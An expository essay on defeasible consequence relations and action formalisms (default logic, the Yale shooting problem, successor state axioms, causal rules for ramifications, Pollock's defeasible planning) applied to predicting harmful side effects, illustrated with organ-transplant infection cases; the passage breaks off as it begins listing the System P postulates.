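# Defeasible consequence relations for reasoning about the undesirable side effects of proposed actions

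## Concluding that actions will do harm, and taking it back

A defeasible consequence relation is a relation between premises and conclusions in which adding a premise can remove a conclusion. In deductive logic, whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more are added. Defeasible relations suit agents, human or artificial, that have to judge before acting whether an action will have unintended bad results. Such an agent seldom knows everything relevant, so it has to draw conclusions early and be able to withdraw them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, Aristotle already held that everyday practical matters rest on generalisations that are true only "for the most part". The formal study of reasoning with such generalisations dates mostly from the last forty years or so, and artificial intelligence researchers prompted much of it.

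A hospital offers a patient a lung from a donor who died with hepatitis C, a viral infection of the liver. An agent advising the hospital knows that infected organs pass the virus on, so it concludes that the transplant will give the patient hepatitis C, which counts against going ahead. Then test results show that the patient already has hepatitis C. The agent stops counting the infection as a harm of the transplant, though it still believes that the donor had the virus and that infected organs transmit it.

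Cases like this one are the standard examples for ProCLAIM, a model that researchers developed between 2005 and 2012 for deliberating about safety-critical actions. They illustrate a pattern of reasoning and are not current medical advice. *Donor-derived viral infections* (Peghin and Grossi, 2026) describes how hospitals once discarded organs from donors with hepatitis C or reserved them for patients who already had the virus. Doctors now also transplant them into uninfected patients and treat the infection with drugs.

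### The ingredients of the case

ProCLAIM separates five things that an informal telling runs together.

- The background theory, written Γ, holds the general rules that connect facts and actions with effects. In the transplant case it includes the rule that an organ from a donor with hepatitis C normally infects the person who receives it.
- The contextual facts, C, are what the agent takes to be true in the case at hand. At first they include the donor's infection, and later the patient's infection too.
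- The actions, A, are what someone proposes to do: transplant this lung into this patient.
- A side effect, S, is a result of the actions other than the one they are meant to bring about. The hospital wants the patient to breathe better. The side effect is that the lung passes hepatitis C to the patient.
- An undesirable goal, g, is a bad outcome that a side effect may amount to, such as a severe infection. The name is slightly odd, since nobody aims at it. It is a state that the agent wants to avoid.

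The agent's prediction has the form `Γ ∪ C ∪ A |~ S`, where `|~` stands for defeasible consequence. This means that the side effect `S` follows from the background theory `Γ`, the facts `C` and the proposed actions `A`, unless further information overturns the conclusion.

Facts and actions both serve as premises, but the agent discovers facts and chooses actions, so it can sometimes remove an unwelcome conclusion by proposing a further action. The background theory differs from both because it carries over from case to case. The agent will need the same rules for the next donor and the next patient, which is a good reason not to change them every time a case has an unusual feature.

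### Consequence and monotonicity

A consequence relation holds between a set of premises and a single sentence when the sentence follows from the premises. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* says that, in classical logic, a sentence φ follows from a set of premises Σ when φ is true on every interpretation on which all of Σ is true. An interpretation is, roughly, one complete way things could be.

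Monotonicity is an immediate result of that definition. Stated for any consequence relation, with `⊢` standing for "follows", it is the condition that

```
if Σ ⊢ φ, then Σ ∪ Σ' ⊢ φ
```

for every further set of premises Σ'. A new premise can only rule interpretations out. Since φ was true on all the interpretations that were left before, it is true on all that are left afterwards. Mathematics depends on this, because a theorem must not lapse when somebody proves another one.

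A defeasible relation asks for less. One common way to define it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives in its entry on defeasible reasoning, is to require only that the conclusion be true in the most normal situations in which the premises are true. A new premise can then rule out exactly those situations, and in the most normal of the remainder the conclusion may be false. Take all the situations in which a surgeon transplants a lung from a donor with hepatitis C. In the normal ones the patient arrives without the virus, catches it and is worse off. The news that the patient had hepatitis C all along excludes every one of them. So, writing "harm" for the claim that the transplant does the patient harm by infection:

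```
Γ, donor infected, transplant  |~  harm
Γ, donor infected, transplant, patient already infected  does not |~  harm
```

The added fact is a defeater, meaning a fact or action whose addition stops a defeasible conclusion from following. The information the agent had in the first line supported its conclusion, so the defeater does not show that the agent reasoned badly there.

With this flexibility, true premises no longer guarantee a true conclusion, as they do in deduction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes defeasible logics as giving up that guarantee for conclusions that hold plausibly, probably or typically. An agent that reasons this way will sometimes predict a harm that does not happen, or fail to predict one that does.

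A withdrawn conclusion can also be restored. In the textbook example, a mammal presumably does not fly, a bat presumably does, and a baby bat does not yet. Transplant medicine provides another example. Hepatitis D is a virus that can replicate only with the help of hepatitis B. Where donor and patient both have hepatitis B and neither has active hepatitis D, Peghin and Grossi allow the transplant of any organ. If a test then finds active hepatitis D in the donor and the patient is free of it, they advise against transplanting any organ, because the second infection could be fatal. An agent with no test result for the patient would do well to presume that the patient is free of hepatitis D and warn against the transplant. If the patient then tests positive for hepatitis D as well, the transplant is acceptable again, so the agent's verdict has changed twice even though it has only gained information.

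### Why a strict rule gives the wrong answer

In ordinary logic, a rule without exceptions can produce the warning, but the agent can't then take it back. Suppose the background theory contains the rule that if the donor has hepatitis C and the patient receives the organ, the transplant does harm. The agent first concludes, as expected, that the transplant will do harm. When it learns that the patient already has the virus, the same conclusion still follows, because ordinary logic is monotonic, and nothing the agent learns later can remove it.

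Adding a second strict rule, that a transplant does no harm by infection if the patient already has the virus, makes matters worse because the premises then imply both that there is harm and that there is none. In classical logic, every sentence follows from a contradiction.

The remaining option is to write the exceptions into the rule, but even "the transplant does harm if the donor has hepatitis C and the patient does not" is not enough. Donors with virus in the blood almost always transmit it, but some donors have antibodies and no detectable virus in the blood, and Peghin and Grossi put the rate of transmission from their livers at 9% to 16%. The rule therefore needs a clause about the kind of test, another about antiviral treatment, and probably a third about whether the patient can get the drugs and tolerate them.

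The entry on defeasible reasoning has an argument against this strategy. The argument is about laws of nature, but it applies directly here. A complete list of exceptions would be extremely cumbersome. Worse, some exceptions have not yet been met or imagined, so a rule presented as listing them all misstates what its author knows. For example, the drugs that changed hepatitis C treatment came into use in the 2010s, so someone writing out the rule in 2005 would have had no reason to mention them.

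Even a complete list of exceptions would leave another problem, which may be the more serious one for an agent with incomplete information. A strict rule with its exceptions written in yields a conclusion only after the agent has established that none of them applies. At the start of the transplant case, the agent does not know whether the patient has hepatitis C, so it cannot draw a warning from the amended rule when a warning is most useful. The agent needs to be allowed to presume that an exception is absent until it has some sign of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that presumption as part of prediction in general, since anyone who makes a prediction has to assume that no unknown factor will interfere. Concluding that an action will have a side effect is also a prediction, so adding more rules does not seem to remove the need for this presumption.

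Something similar has happened in lung transplantation. In *Revisiting extended-criteria donors in lung transplantation*, Vanluyten, Novysedlak and colleagues (2026) recount how surgeons long relied on fixed criteria dating from around the 1990s, including a donor under 50, no history of smoking and a ratio of blood oxygen to inhaled oxygen above 350 mmHg. These criteria excluded many usable lungs. A low oxygen ratio can come from ventilator settings, secretions in the airway or collapsed tissue that a clinician can re-expand, and each of these in effect defeats the conclusion that the lung is poor. In the United States, the share of lung donors who met the standard criteria fell from 34% in 2005 to 14% in 2018, and Vanluyten and colleagues recommend assessing each donor individually. The rigid form of the criteria was only part of the problem, since some of them also rested on weak evidence.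 Large studies have since found that donor age does not independently predict whether the recipient dies.

Excess caution also does harm. Peghin and Grossi cite findings that patients who decline organs with an infection risk die on the waiting list more often than patients who accept them. An agent that could never take back a prediction of harm would steer people towards declining such organs.

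### Adding, removing and changing premises

Agents also drop conclusions for reasons that have nothing to do with defeasible logic, and the differences are easy to miss from outside.

Suppose the laboratory reports that it mixed up two samples and that the donor never had hepatitis C. The agent deletes "the donor has hepatitis C" from its facts and loses its prediction of infection. This would happen in any logic, including a monotonic one, because monotonicity guarantees only that conclusions survive when premises are added. When the agent learns the patient's test result, however, it adds a premise, deletes none, and still loses a conclusion. This is possible only if its consequence relation is defeasible.

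A third kind of change affects the background theory. For years it was sound to hold that a lung from a donor with hepatitis C would leave an uninfected patient with a dangerous disease that was hard to treat, since older treatment with interferon had poor results in transplant patients. Direct-acting antivirals can now clear the virus, and Peghin and Grossi report that patients cured this way do about as well as patients whose donors never had it. An agent with the old rule needs to replace it rather than add another fact about the current patient, and the new rule affects every later case.

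In belief revision theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), expansion adds a sentence to a body of beliefs, contraction removes one, and revision adds one while removing whatever conflicts with it. The standard construction of revision first contracts by the negation of the new sentence and then expands by the sentence itself: `K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p`. The theory's consequence operation is monotonic. An agent can therefore withdraw a prediction of harm using only classical logic, so the withdrawal alone is not evidence that it reasons defeasibly.

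A better test is to look at what else the agent gave up when it withdrew its conclusion that the action would do harm. If an agent's background theory contains strict rules both for harm and for its absence, the patient's test result creates a contradiction, and the agent must discard the result, its belief that the donor was infected, or one of the rules. If it discards the rule about infected organs, it reaches the right conclusion about this patient but gives no warning when the next patient, who is uninfected, is offered a similar lung. A defeasible agent keeps the rule and does not draw the conclusion of harm in this case.

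Whether an agent takes back a prediction of harm also depends on how it stores its beliefs. Belief revision theorists distinguish beliefs that an agent holds in their own right from those it only derives, which disappear when their support does. Suppose two agents predict infection, one by deriving it from the donor's test result and the other by recording it as a separate fact. If the laboratory then corrects the result to negative, the first agent drops the prediction, but the second keeps warning of infection.

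Revising beliefs and reasoning defeasibly describe much of the same behaviour. David Makinson and Peter Gärdenfors showed in 1991 how to define a defeasible consequence relation in terms of belief revision. Given a starting set of beliefs, β follows defeasibly from α whenever adding α to those beliefs, with any adjustments this forces, would result in believing β. This yields a separate relation for each starting set rather than a single relation for all of them. The practical question is whether the general rules remain available for the next case.

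An agent can also withdraw a conclusion when its premises haven't changed. If the patient's infection was in the file from the beginning, but the agent only later noticed its relevance to the lung, the agent withdraws its prediction after further thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the internal dynamics of defeasible reasoning, and distinguishes it from the external dynamics, in which new information prompts the change. Monotonicity and nonmonotonicity concern only the external dynamics.

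### Whether it will happen, and whether it is bad

"The transplant will do harm" combines the claim that the side effect will occur with the claim that it is undesirable in this case. Each claim has its own defeaters. For example, if the donor has hepatitis C antibodies but no detectable virus, the agent has reason to doubt that the lung will transmit the infection, but no new reason to doubt that the infection would be undesirable.

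The timing of antiviral treatment determines which conclusion the agent takes back. The treatment is a complementary action, one proposed to prevent a side effect of the main action. If doctors start the drugs before the operation or within about a week of it, they can keep the virus from establishing itself in the blood, and the predicted infection does not occur. Many hospitals instead wait until the virus is detectable and then treat it. The prediction of infection was then correct, but it no longer follows that the infection is severe. An added action can also support new conclusions. Peghin and Grossi list interactions with other drugs among the things doctors must consider when choosing antivirals, so the agent has to run the inference again with the treatment included in A.

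The side effect in the original case can be described in two ways. If it is that virus from the donor enters the patient, it may well happen to a patient who already has hepatitis C, and the earlier infection affects whether it matters. If it is that an uninfected patient becomes infected, it cannot happen to this patient. Both descriptions lead to the same advice, but an agent that mixes them up could look for the wrong evidence. A formal definition of side effects, added later in ProCLAIM, resolved the ambiguity.

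A 2012 example from the ProCLAIM literature shows why an agent should not always dismiss the risk of infection because the patient is already infected. The donor and the patient both have HIV, and the danger is superinfection, a second infection on top of the existing one. Later transplants between people with HIV suggest that this danger is small. Peghin and Grossi report that superinfection from the donor is rare, which bears on whether the side effect will occur, and that its clinical consequences appear negligible, which bears on whether it would be harmful.

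## Deriving what an action changes, 1969 to 1998

To predict what a transplant will do, an agent needs the rule that an infected organ infects its recipient, but it also has to know what the operation changes, which facts about the patient stay the same, and what the changes lead to. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program to choose its actions by deriving, from formulas about the world, which strategy would reach its assigned goal. An agent that looks for side effects must make the same kind of inference about everything the strategy brings about.

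In their language, the situation calculus, formulas can refer to states of the world, called situations. If `s` is a situation and `a` is an action, `do(a, s)` is the situation that results from performing `a` in `s`. A fluent is a statement whose truth can vary between situations, such as "the patient has hepatitis C".

### What the background theory has to contain

In *Metatheory of actions*, Herzig and Varzinczak (2018) divide a theory of action into four kinds of law, which they illustrate with an example about a turkey and a gun.

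- Effect laws connect an action with its results. If the gun is loaded, the turkey is dead after the shot.
- Static laws hold in every possible state and mention no action. If a turkey is walking, it is alive.
- Executability laws give conditions under which an agent can certainly perform an action. Anyone who has a gun can shoot.
- Inexecutability laws give conditions that rule an action out. Nobody can shoot without a gun.

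Side effects follow from the effect laws and the static laws, but in classical logic these laws don't imply that everything else stays the same. In Herzig and Varzinczak's example, it does not follow that someone who has a gun still has it after loading it. The frame problem is how to represent everything an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. An agent that has not solved it can derive that the patient has a new lung after the operation, but not that the patient is still allergic to penicillin, so it can't predict what a dose of penicillin will do the next day.

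One could write a separate axiom for each fluent that each action leaves unchanged. With 100 actions and 1,000 fluents, that would take nearly 100,000 axioms, and some of them would sometimes be false.

The qualification problem is that nobody can list all the conditions an action's success depends on. *Reasoning about Action* (Vo and Foo, 2011) gives the example of starting a car. People make sure they have the key, but they don't check that nothing is blocking the tailpipe. The rule about infected donors had the same problem, since its list of exceptions kept growing. John McCarthy described the qualification problem in 1977 and conjectured that the frame problem might be a special case of it.

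Vo and Foo also point out that an action can fail in its purpose and still have all its side effects. A bulletproof jacket stops a shot from killing, but the shot still makes a loud noise and empties the cartridge. An agent that recorded the jacket as making shooting impossible would also stop predicting the noise.

The ramification problem is how to derive an action's indirect effects without listing them under that action. Flipping up the last latch of a suitcase opens the suitcase, although a description of the flip would mention only the latch. Lin (2011) gives a programming example in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*. When a program changes the value of a pointer, which refers to a place in memory, the values of all other pointers to that place change too. These changes are hard to list in a large program, but the principle behind them can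 be stated in one sentence. Much unintended harm is probably an indirect effect of this kind, since people usually describe an action by its purpose.

### Default logic

Raymond Reiter's default logic (1980) was one of the first formal systems that seemed able to handle persistence. As Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, define it, a default theory is a pair (D, W). W is a set of ordinary sentences that the agent takes as certain. D is a set of defaults, which are rules of the form

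```
p : q1, ..., qn / r
```

An agent may conclude `r` if it has derived `p` and each of `q1` to `qn` is consistent with what it accepts. `p` is the prerequisite, the `q`s are the justifications and `r` is the consequent. In the terms of the transplant case, the defaults and the general sentences in W make up the background theory, while the particular sentences in W give the contextual facts and the proposed actions. The rule about infected donors becomes

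```
infectedDonor ∧ transplant : harm / harm
```

The phrase "consistent with what it accepts" is circular, because what the agent accepts depends on which defaults it has applied. Reiter handled this by guessing a set of sentences E and then checking it. The check builds a second set, starting from W and repeatedly adding whatever follows by classical logic, together with the consequent of every default whose prerequisite is already in the second set and whose justifications are consistent with E. If the second set is identical to E when nothing more can be added, E is an extension. A candidate fails if it leaves out something the defaults support or contains something they don't.

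If W contains only `infectedDonor` and `transplant`, a candidate without `harm` fails, because the default applies and adds `harm`. The candidate that adds `harm` and its logical consequences to W reproduces itself, so it is the only extension. If W also contains `infectedPatient` and `infectedPatient → ¬harm`, the default stays in D and can still apply to other patients, but it doesn't apply here because its justification contradicts W. The only extension then contains `¬harm`.

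If the rule about infected patients is also a default, `infectedPatient : ¬harm / ¬harm`, the theory has two extensions. One contains `harm` and the other `¬harm`, since applying either default blocks the other. A sceptical reasoner, who accepts only what is in every extension, draws no conclusion about harm. A credulous reasoner, who accepts what is in any one extension, can draw either conclusion. Some theories have no extension. For example, a theory whose only default is `: ¬a / a` has none, because applying the default removes the condition for applying it.

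Reiter proposed to solve the frame problem with a default for persistence:

```
Holds(f, s) : Holds(f, do(a, s)) / Holds(f, do(a, s))
```

The frame default lets us conclude that a fluent that holds before an action still holds afterwards, provided that this is consistent with what else we know. Together with a matching default for false fluents, it would replace the 100,000 axioms. In *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*, Lifschitz gives the example of Alice, who is in a room, and Bob, who then enters it. We can conclude by default that Alice is still in the room, but the matching default does not let us conclude that Bob is still outside, because that would contradict the effect of entering. Lifschitz notes that Reiter did not try the idea on any particular domain, so in 1980 one could say only that it looked promising.

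### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, carried out a test of this kind on a very small example, which became known as the Yale shooting problem after the university where they worked. A man, called Fred in later versions, is alive. Someone loads a gun, waits and then shoots him. The question is whether Fred is dead after the shot.

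Their theory has four axioms.

1. Fred is alive in the initial situation, S0.
2. After any loading, the gun is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded and someone shoots, Fred is dead afterwards, and his being alive is abnormal with respect to that shot.
4. If a fluent holds before an action and is not abnormal with respect to it, the fluent still holds afterwards.

"Abnormal" here means that something about the action stops the fluent from holding. To these axioms they added the default `: ¬Ab(f, a, s) / ¬Ab(f, a, s)`, so an agent assumes that nothing is abnormal unless it has to. Waiting has no listed effects. S1, S2 and S3 are the situations after loading, waiting and shooting.

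An agent that reasons forwards in time gets the expected answer. The gun is loaded in S1. Nothing suggests that waiting is abnormal, so the agent assumes it isn't and concludes that the gun is still loaded in S2. By axiom 3, Fred is dead in S3. The only abnormality is that the shot ended his life.

But the agent could equally start with the last action, the shot. It has not yet derived that the shot is abnormal for Fred's being alive, so it assumes the shot isn't. Axiom 3, read in reverse, then implies that the gun wasn't loaded in S2. But it was loaded in S1, so by axiom 4 something abnormal happened to it during the wait. Fred survives, and the only abnormality is that waiting unloaded the gun.

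| Situation | Extension in which Fred dies | Extension in which Fred survives |
|---|---|---|
| S0, at the start | alive | alive |
| S1, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S2, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S3, after shooting | dead | alive |
| Abnormality | the shot ends Fred's life | the wait unloads the gun |

Both sets pass Reiter's check, so both are extensions. Minimizing abnormalities does not decide between them, because each has exactly one and neither set of abnormalities contains the other. The only conclusion about S3 that holds in both is that Fred is dead or alive.

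Suppose the shooter is only testing the gun and has not noticed Fred behind the target, so Fred's death would be a side effect. A sceptical agent gives no warning, although it knows that the gun was loaded and that loaded guns kill. A credulous agent can predict that Fred will die, but can just as well predict that he will survive.

An agent that is credulous about harm, warning whenever the harm occurs in at least one extension, would give the right warning for Fred but unfounded warnings in other cases. Suppose someone fills a fire extinguisher, waits, and sprays a fire. The axioms have exactly the same form, with "burning" in place of "alive" and "filled" in place of "loaded", so there is an extension in which the extinguisher empties without cause during the wait and the house burns down. The credulous agent would warn of this every time. The fault is therefore in the set of extensions,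 and a different policy for reading them does not repair it.

Hanks and McDermott showed that the same problem arises in circumscription, McCarthy's method of assuming that as little as possible is abnormal, and in a logic that McDermott had developed. They explained that the intended extension results from making assumptions of normality in chronological order, which none of the three systems could express. Yoav Shoham had already proposed a logic that selects the outcomes in which abnormalities occur as late as possible, and the idea of preferring some models to others later became a general approach to defeasible inference. This did little to reassure Hanks and McDermott, who argued that the conclusions now depended entirely on the ordering, and that one had to justify it separately for each kind of problem. The ordering can be wrong even for guns, since it is reasonable to assume that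 a gun loaded several years before the shot is no longer loaded.

Lifschitz adds a correction that came too late to save the reputation of Reiter's default in the 1980s. Hanks and McDermott had tested a default about abnormality, not the persistence default that Reiter wrote down. Changing the default would not have been enough by itself, since the backward argument depends on reading "if loaded, then dead" in reverse. Hudson Turner later avoided this by writing effects as inference rules:

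```
loaded before the shot  /  not alive after it
```

An agent can use this rule only from left to right, so Fred's survival does not support the conclusion that the gun was unloaded. The gun stays loaded through the wait by persistence, and the agent infers from the rule that Fred dies, which leaves only the intended extension.

Vo and Foo object that agents sometimes need to reason backwards. An agent that sees Fred walking about after the shot should wonder whether the gun was really loaded. An agent that has to learn from harms it wrongly predicted needs such inferences, and it isn't clear how to recover them once the formalism blocks them.

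### Successor state axioms

Reiter's own later solution, published in 1991, does without defaults. According to Vo and Foo, it combines two earlier proposals for generating persistence axioms from a description of effects. For each fluent F there is one successor state axiom:

```
F(do(a, s))  ↔  γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))
```

Here `γ⁺` lists all the ways in which an action can make F true, and `γ⁻` all the ways in which one can make it false. F holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. For the shooting story, the axioms are

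```
loaded(do(a, s))  ↔  a = load ∨ loaded(s)
alive(do(a, s))   ↔  alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ loaded(s))
```

The gun is loaded in S1 because someone loaded it, and in S2 because it was loaded in S1. Fred is alive in S2, but he is then shot with the loaded gun, so he is not alive in S3. Ordinary deduction gives only this answer. The alternative in which waiting unloads the gun is now a contradiction, because no action in the list unloads it.

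The solution depends on the "only if" half of the axiom, which in effect states that the lists are complete. Vo and Foo identify two assumptions behind solutions of this type: that actions always succeed, and that the agent knows of every action that could change a fluent. If it turns out that Fred is wearing a bulletproof jacket, adding that fact does not block the conclusion that he dies, because the relation is monotonic. Somebody has to rewrite the axiom for "alive" to mention jackets. Strict rules had the same difficulty with the infected patient, but here it lies in the description of the action rather than in the harm rule. Reiter's axioms solve the frame problem where the lists are complete, but not the qualification problem.

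In *Defaults in Action*, Strass and Thielscher restore some defeasibility. They keep monotonic axioms of this kind to describe change and add defaults about the state of the world, for example that the gun is not broken. An agent then concludes that the shot is possible and that its target dies, and withdraws both conclusions if it learns of a fault. Strass and Thielscher prove that, for a restricted class of theories, the agent needs to apply such defaults only once, to the initial situation, and can derive the rest by ordinary deduction.

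They also show how the reasoning can fail outside that class. Suppose paper aeroplanes fly by default, and an agent folds a sheet into one. After the fold, the agent correctly concludes that the aeroplane flies. But the folding axiom does not list flight as an effect, and any fluent that holds after an action without being one of its effects must have held before. The agent therefore concludes that the flat sheet was already flying. The error arises because flight is an indirect effect of folding, and the agent treats its list of direct effects as complete.

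### Indirect effects and the suitcase

The obvious way to obtain indirect effects is from static laws, which this literature also calls state constraints. An agent changes one fluent, and the constraint forces others to change with it. A suitcase with two latches, an example that Fangzhen Lin used in 1995, shows why this fails. The suitcase is open whenever both latches are up:

```
up1 ∧ up2 → open
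```

At the start, latch 1 is down, latch 2 is up and the suitcase is closed. The agent flips latch 1 up, and the suitcase should open.

McCain and Turner (1995), in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications*, give a definition that makes it possible to work out what follows. Describe a state by listing which fluents are true and which are false in it. Let `s` be the state before the action, `s'` a candidate for the state after it, `E` the action's direct effects and `B` the constraints. Then `s'` is a possible next state if

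```
s' = { L : (s ∩ s') ∪ E ∪ B ⊢ L }
```

where `L` ranges over fluents and their negations. The part that the old and new states share, `s ∩ s'`, holds by persistence. Everything else in the new state has to follow from that part, the direct effects and the constraints. As with Reiter's extensions, a candidate has to reproduce itself.

In the expected outcome, both latches are up and the suitcase is open. Only `up2` carries over from the old state. The fact `up2`, the direct effect `up1` and the constraint together yield `open`, so the candidate passes.

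The outcome in which latch 1 is up, latch 2 is down and the suitcase is still closed also passes. This time only `¬open` carries over. The latches can't both be up while the suitcase is closed, and latch 1 is up, so latch 2 must be down. That gives the same outcome again, which is what the test requires. The constraint therefore allows flipping one latch up to move the other one down.

Mere consistency with the constraint lets this happen, because an implication has no direction. It excludes a closed suitcase with both latches up, but it doesn't settle which of the three fluents should give way. McCain and Turner therefore replace the constraint with a causal rule, which they first treat as an inference rule that runs only forwards:

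```
up1 ∧ up2 ⇒ open
```

The expected outcome passes as before. The other outcome contains `¬open` and `up1`, but the rule derives nothing from them. Since nothing else yields `¬up2`, this outcome fails. The two remaining combinations in which latch 1 is up also fail, so the suitcase opens.

Lin (1995) reaches the same result in *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* with a new predicate, `Caused(p, v, s)`. It means that something, which the agent need not identify, causes `p` to have truth value `v` in situation `s`. The suitcase rule becomes "if both latches are up in `s`, then `Caused(open, true, s)`". A fluent keeps its value unless something causes it to change. Nothing causes latch 2 to go down, so it stays up, and the two raised latches cause the suitcase to be open.

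McCain and Turner describe the shift as replacing "implied" with "caused" in the definition of an indirect effect. This change also affects which actions are possible. In Herzig and Varzinczak's example, teasing a turkey makes it walk, and everything that walks is alive. Classical logic then implies that the turkey is alive after any teasing, even if it was dead before. Under the causal rule that not being alive causes not walking, an action that directly causes walking has no possible next state when the turkey is dead. McCain and Turner conclude that an agent can't perform an action that implies a change it does not cause.

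Causal rules can still be too strict. In *Handling Defeasibilities in Action Domains*, Zhang considers a light with two rules: if the switch is on, the light is on, and if there is no power, the light is off. The switch is on, and a fire alarm prompts a robot to cut the power. If the rules are treated as plain constraints, cutting the power turns the switch off. If they are treated as strict causal rules, the switch stays on, but one rule turns the light on and the other turns it off. No next state is possible, so the robot concludes that the power cannot be cut. It therefore would not predict that cutting the power will leave people in the dark.

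Zhang's remedy is to make the switch rule defeasible, so that the switch causes the light to be on unless there is information that the light is off. The transplant rules must also be defeasible. If an infected organ strictly caused infection and early antiviral treatment strictly caused the absence of infection, the rules would imply that no hospital could both transplant such an organ and give the treatment. So causal rules specify the direction of causation, but the agent still needs a defeasible relation to handle exceptions to them.

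These ideas worked outside toy examples. Lifschitz describes the RCS Advisor, a program for checking whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in orbit when parts of its control system had failed. Its programmers stated only the direct effect of flipping a switch, which is that the switch changes position. The program derived the rest from a general description of the system, using a version of Reiter's persistence default. Lin's compiler takes direct effects and causal rules and produces successor state axioms. For the suitcase, it begins with the condition that the suitcase is open after the flip if and only if both latches are up after the flip or it was open before. Latch 1 is certainly up afterwards and latch 2 stays as it was, so this reduces to

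```
open after flipping latch 1  ↔  up2 before ∨ open before
```

The compiler needs a finite list of objects, which limits its use for an agent that has to deal with patients it has never met.

### Side effects as a set of changes

A theory like this yields a simple definition of a side effect. Let `s` be the state before the actions, `s'` the state after them, and `I` the set of results that the agent intends. Then

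```
side effects = (s' \ s) \ I
```

where `\` removes the members of one set from another. The agent collects everything that is true afterwards and was not true before, and takes away what it meant to achieve. If there are several possible next states, a sceptical agent counts a change only if it occurs in all of them, and a credulous agent counts it if it occurs in any. With the plain constraint on the suitcase, a sceptical agent would predict only that latch 1 moves. If a laptop falls out whenever the suitcase opens, it would miss that too.

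Lin's paper on compiling uses "indirect effects" and "side effects" for the same thing, but they differ on the definition above. Whether an effect is direct depends on how the theory is written, while side effects are determined by what the agent is trying to do. The noise of a shot may be a direct effect that nobody wants. The suitcase opening is an indirect effect of flipping the latch, but it is probably the agent's goal. If the agent intends only that the suitcase be open, the movement of the latch counts as a side effect, unless we choose to include the means in `I`.

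For the patient who already has hepatitis C, the answer under this definition depends on the agent's list of fluents. Having the virus is not a change, but carrying virus from this donor may be one, and an agent can't notice that change without a fluent for it.

Comparing the states before and after an action also misses some harms. Suppose a patient is ill and would have recovered without an operation, but remains ill because of it. The operation did harm even though the patient is ill both before and after. To detect this harm, the agent has to compare the outcome with what would have happened if it had not acted. Designers of planners that minimise side effects also have to choose between comparing the outcome with the earlier state and comparing it with the result of not acting.

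### Pollock on unforeseen interference

A planner has to choose actions as well as work out their consequences, and it can't normally investigate everything that might interfere with its choice. In *The Logical Foundations of Goal-Regression Planning in Autonomous Agents* (1998), the philosopher John Pollock argued that an agent in a complicated environment therefore has to accept its plans defeasibly.

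Many planning programs of the time worked backwards from a goal to actions that would achieve it. If the goal had several parts, they planned for each part and combined the results. A step in one part could then undo something that another part relied on. For example, a transplant patient's plan may include antiviral drugs in one part and drugs to prevent rejection in another, and the antivirals may change how the anti-rejection drugs work. The programs dealt with such threats by comparing the listed effects of every step with every condition the plan depended on. This comparison terminates if the lists are finite.

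Pollock objected that an autonomous agent may not be able to compute all the threats. The effects of its actions are whatever follows from its general knowledge and the facts of the case. In first-order logic, a systematic search will eventually find a proof of anything that follows, but no procedure can always establish that something does not follow. A search for interference could therefore go on for ever without finding any or ruling it out, and an agent that waited for the search to finish might never act. The agent should instead adopt a plan when it has reason to think the plan will work and has found no interference, and give the plan up if it finds some later.

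This computational argument depends on how expressive the agent's theory is. If the designer keeps the theory finite, as Lin's compiler requires, the agent can finish the check. But the agent then learns only that nothing *in the theory* interferes. To rely on that result in a hospital, it has to presume that the theory leaves out nothing important, and a new fact can overturn that presumption.

Pollock's conclusion seems better supported by an argument from ignorance than by one from computation. His own account of perception, in *Perceiving and Reasoning About a Changing World*, supports this argument. He points out that an agent can only sample the world, seeing small parts of its surroundings at particular moments while the rest goes on changing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a related point about prediction, which is that agents keep meeting new factors and new combinations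 of factors, and can't verify beforehand that these are causally irrelevant. Neither more computing power nor a finite theory would remove this limit.

It is less obvious what accepting a plan defeasibly involves. Default logic alone doesn't resolve Pollock's worry about computation, because an agent may apply a default only if the justification is consistent with everything it accepts, and checking consistency may never end. The problem is worse than in classical logic. Brewka and colleagues report that in first-order default logic, some conclusions follow that no algorithm can establish. Pollock's argument requires a reasoner that draws a conclusion before it has finished checking and can withdraw it on further thought alone. This kind of defeasibility is a property of the reasoning process, and a consequence relation alone does not provide it. Pollock's program OSCAR reasons by constructing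 arguments and keeping track of which ones defeat which.

The argument also does not show that agents must accept or reject plans outright. It establishes only that they act on an unfinished check, and an agent doing so could still estimate the probability of an interference it has not found and weigh that against the plan's benefits. Pollock's own rules for perception already grade reasons by strength and tie the strengths to probabilities.

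For side effects, the argument's main gap is that it gives no rule for when to stop looking. Finding no interference is weak evidence if the agent has hardly looked, and a planner under time pressure could accept a dangerous plan on that basis. A hospital would require a donor's HIV test result even if nothing in the file suggested infection. An agent that accepts plans defeasibly therefore also needs a list of harms serious enough that it must check for them before presuming they are absent.

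## Standards for defeasible inference, 1985 to 1992

By the mid-1980s researchers had built several formal systems for defeasible reasoning, including default logic and circumscription, but they had no agreed way to judge them. The systems' only common property was nonmonotonicity, which an agent that drew conclusions at random would also have. In 1985 the logician Dov Gabbay proposed three minimal conditions that a consequence relation without monotonicity should satisfy to count as a logic. *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor, 1990) extended his list and identified the kind of model that corresponds to it. *Current and Future Challenges in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Delgrande, Glimm and colleagues, 2023) describes the result as a set of axioms for testing any non-monotonic consequence relation.

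Such postulates determine which of an agent's predictions about side effects should survive new information. Suppose a factory proposes to discharge wastewater into a river. Below, `a |~ c` abbreviates `Γ ∪ C ∪ A |~ S`, with Γ left out and `a` describing both the facts of the case and the proposed actions.

### System P

Kraus and colleagues gave the name system P to the following six postulates, or to sets equivalent to them.

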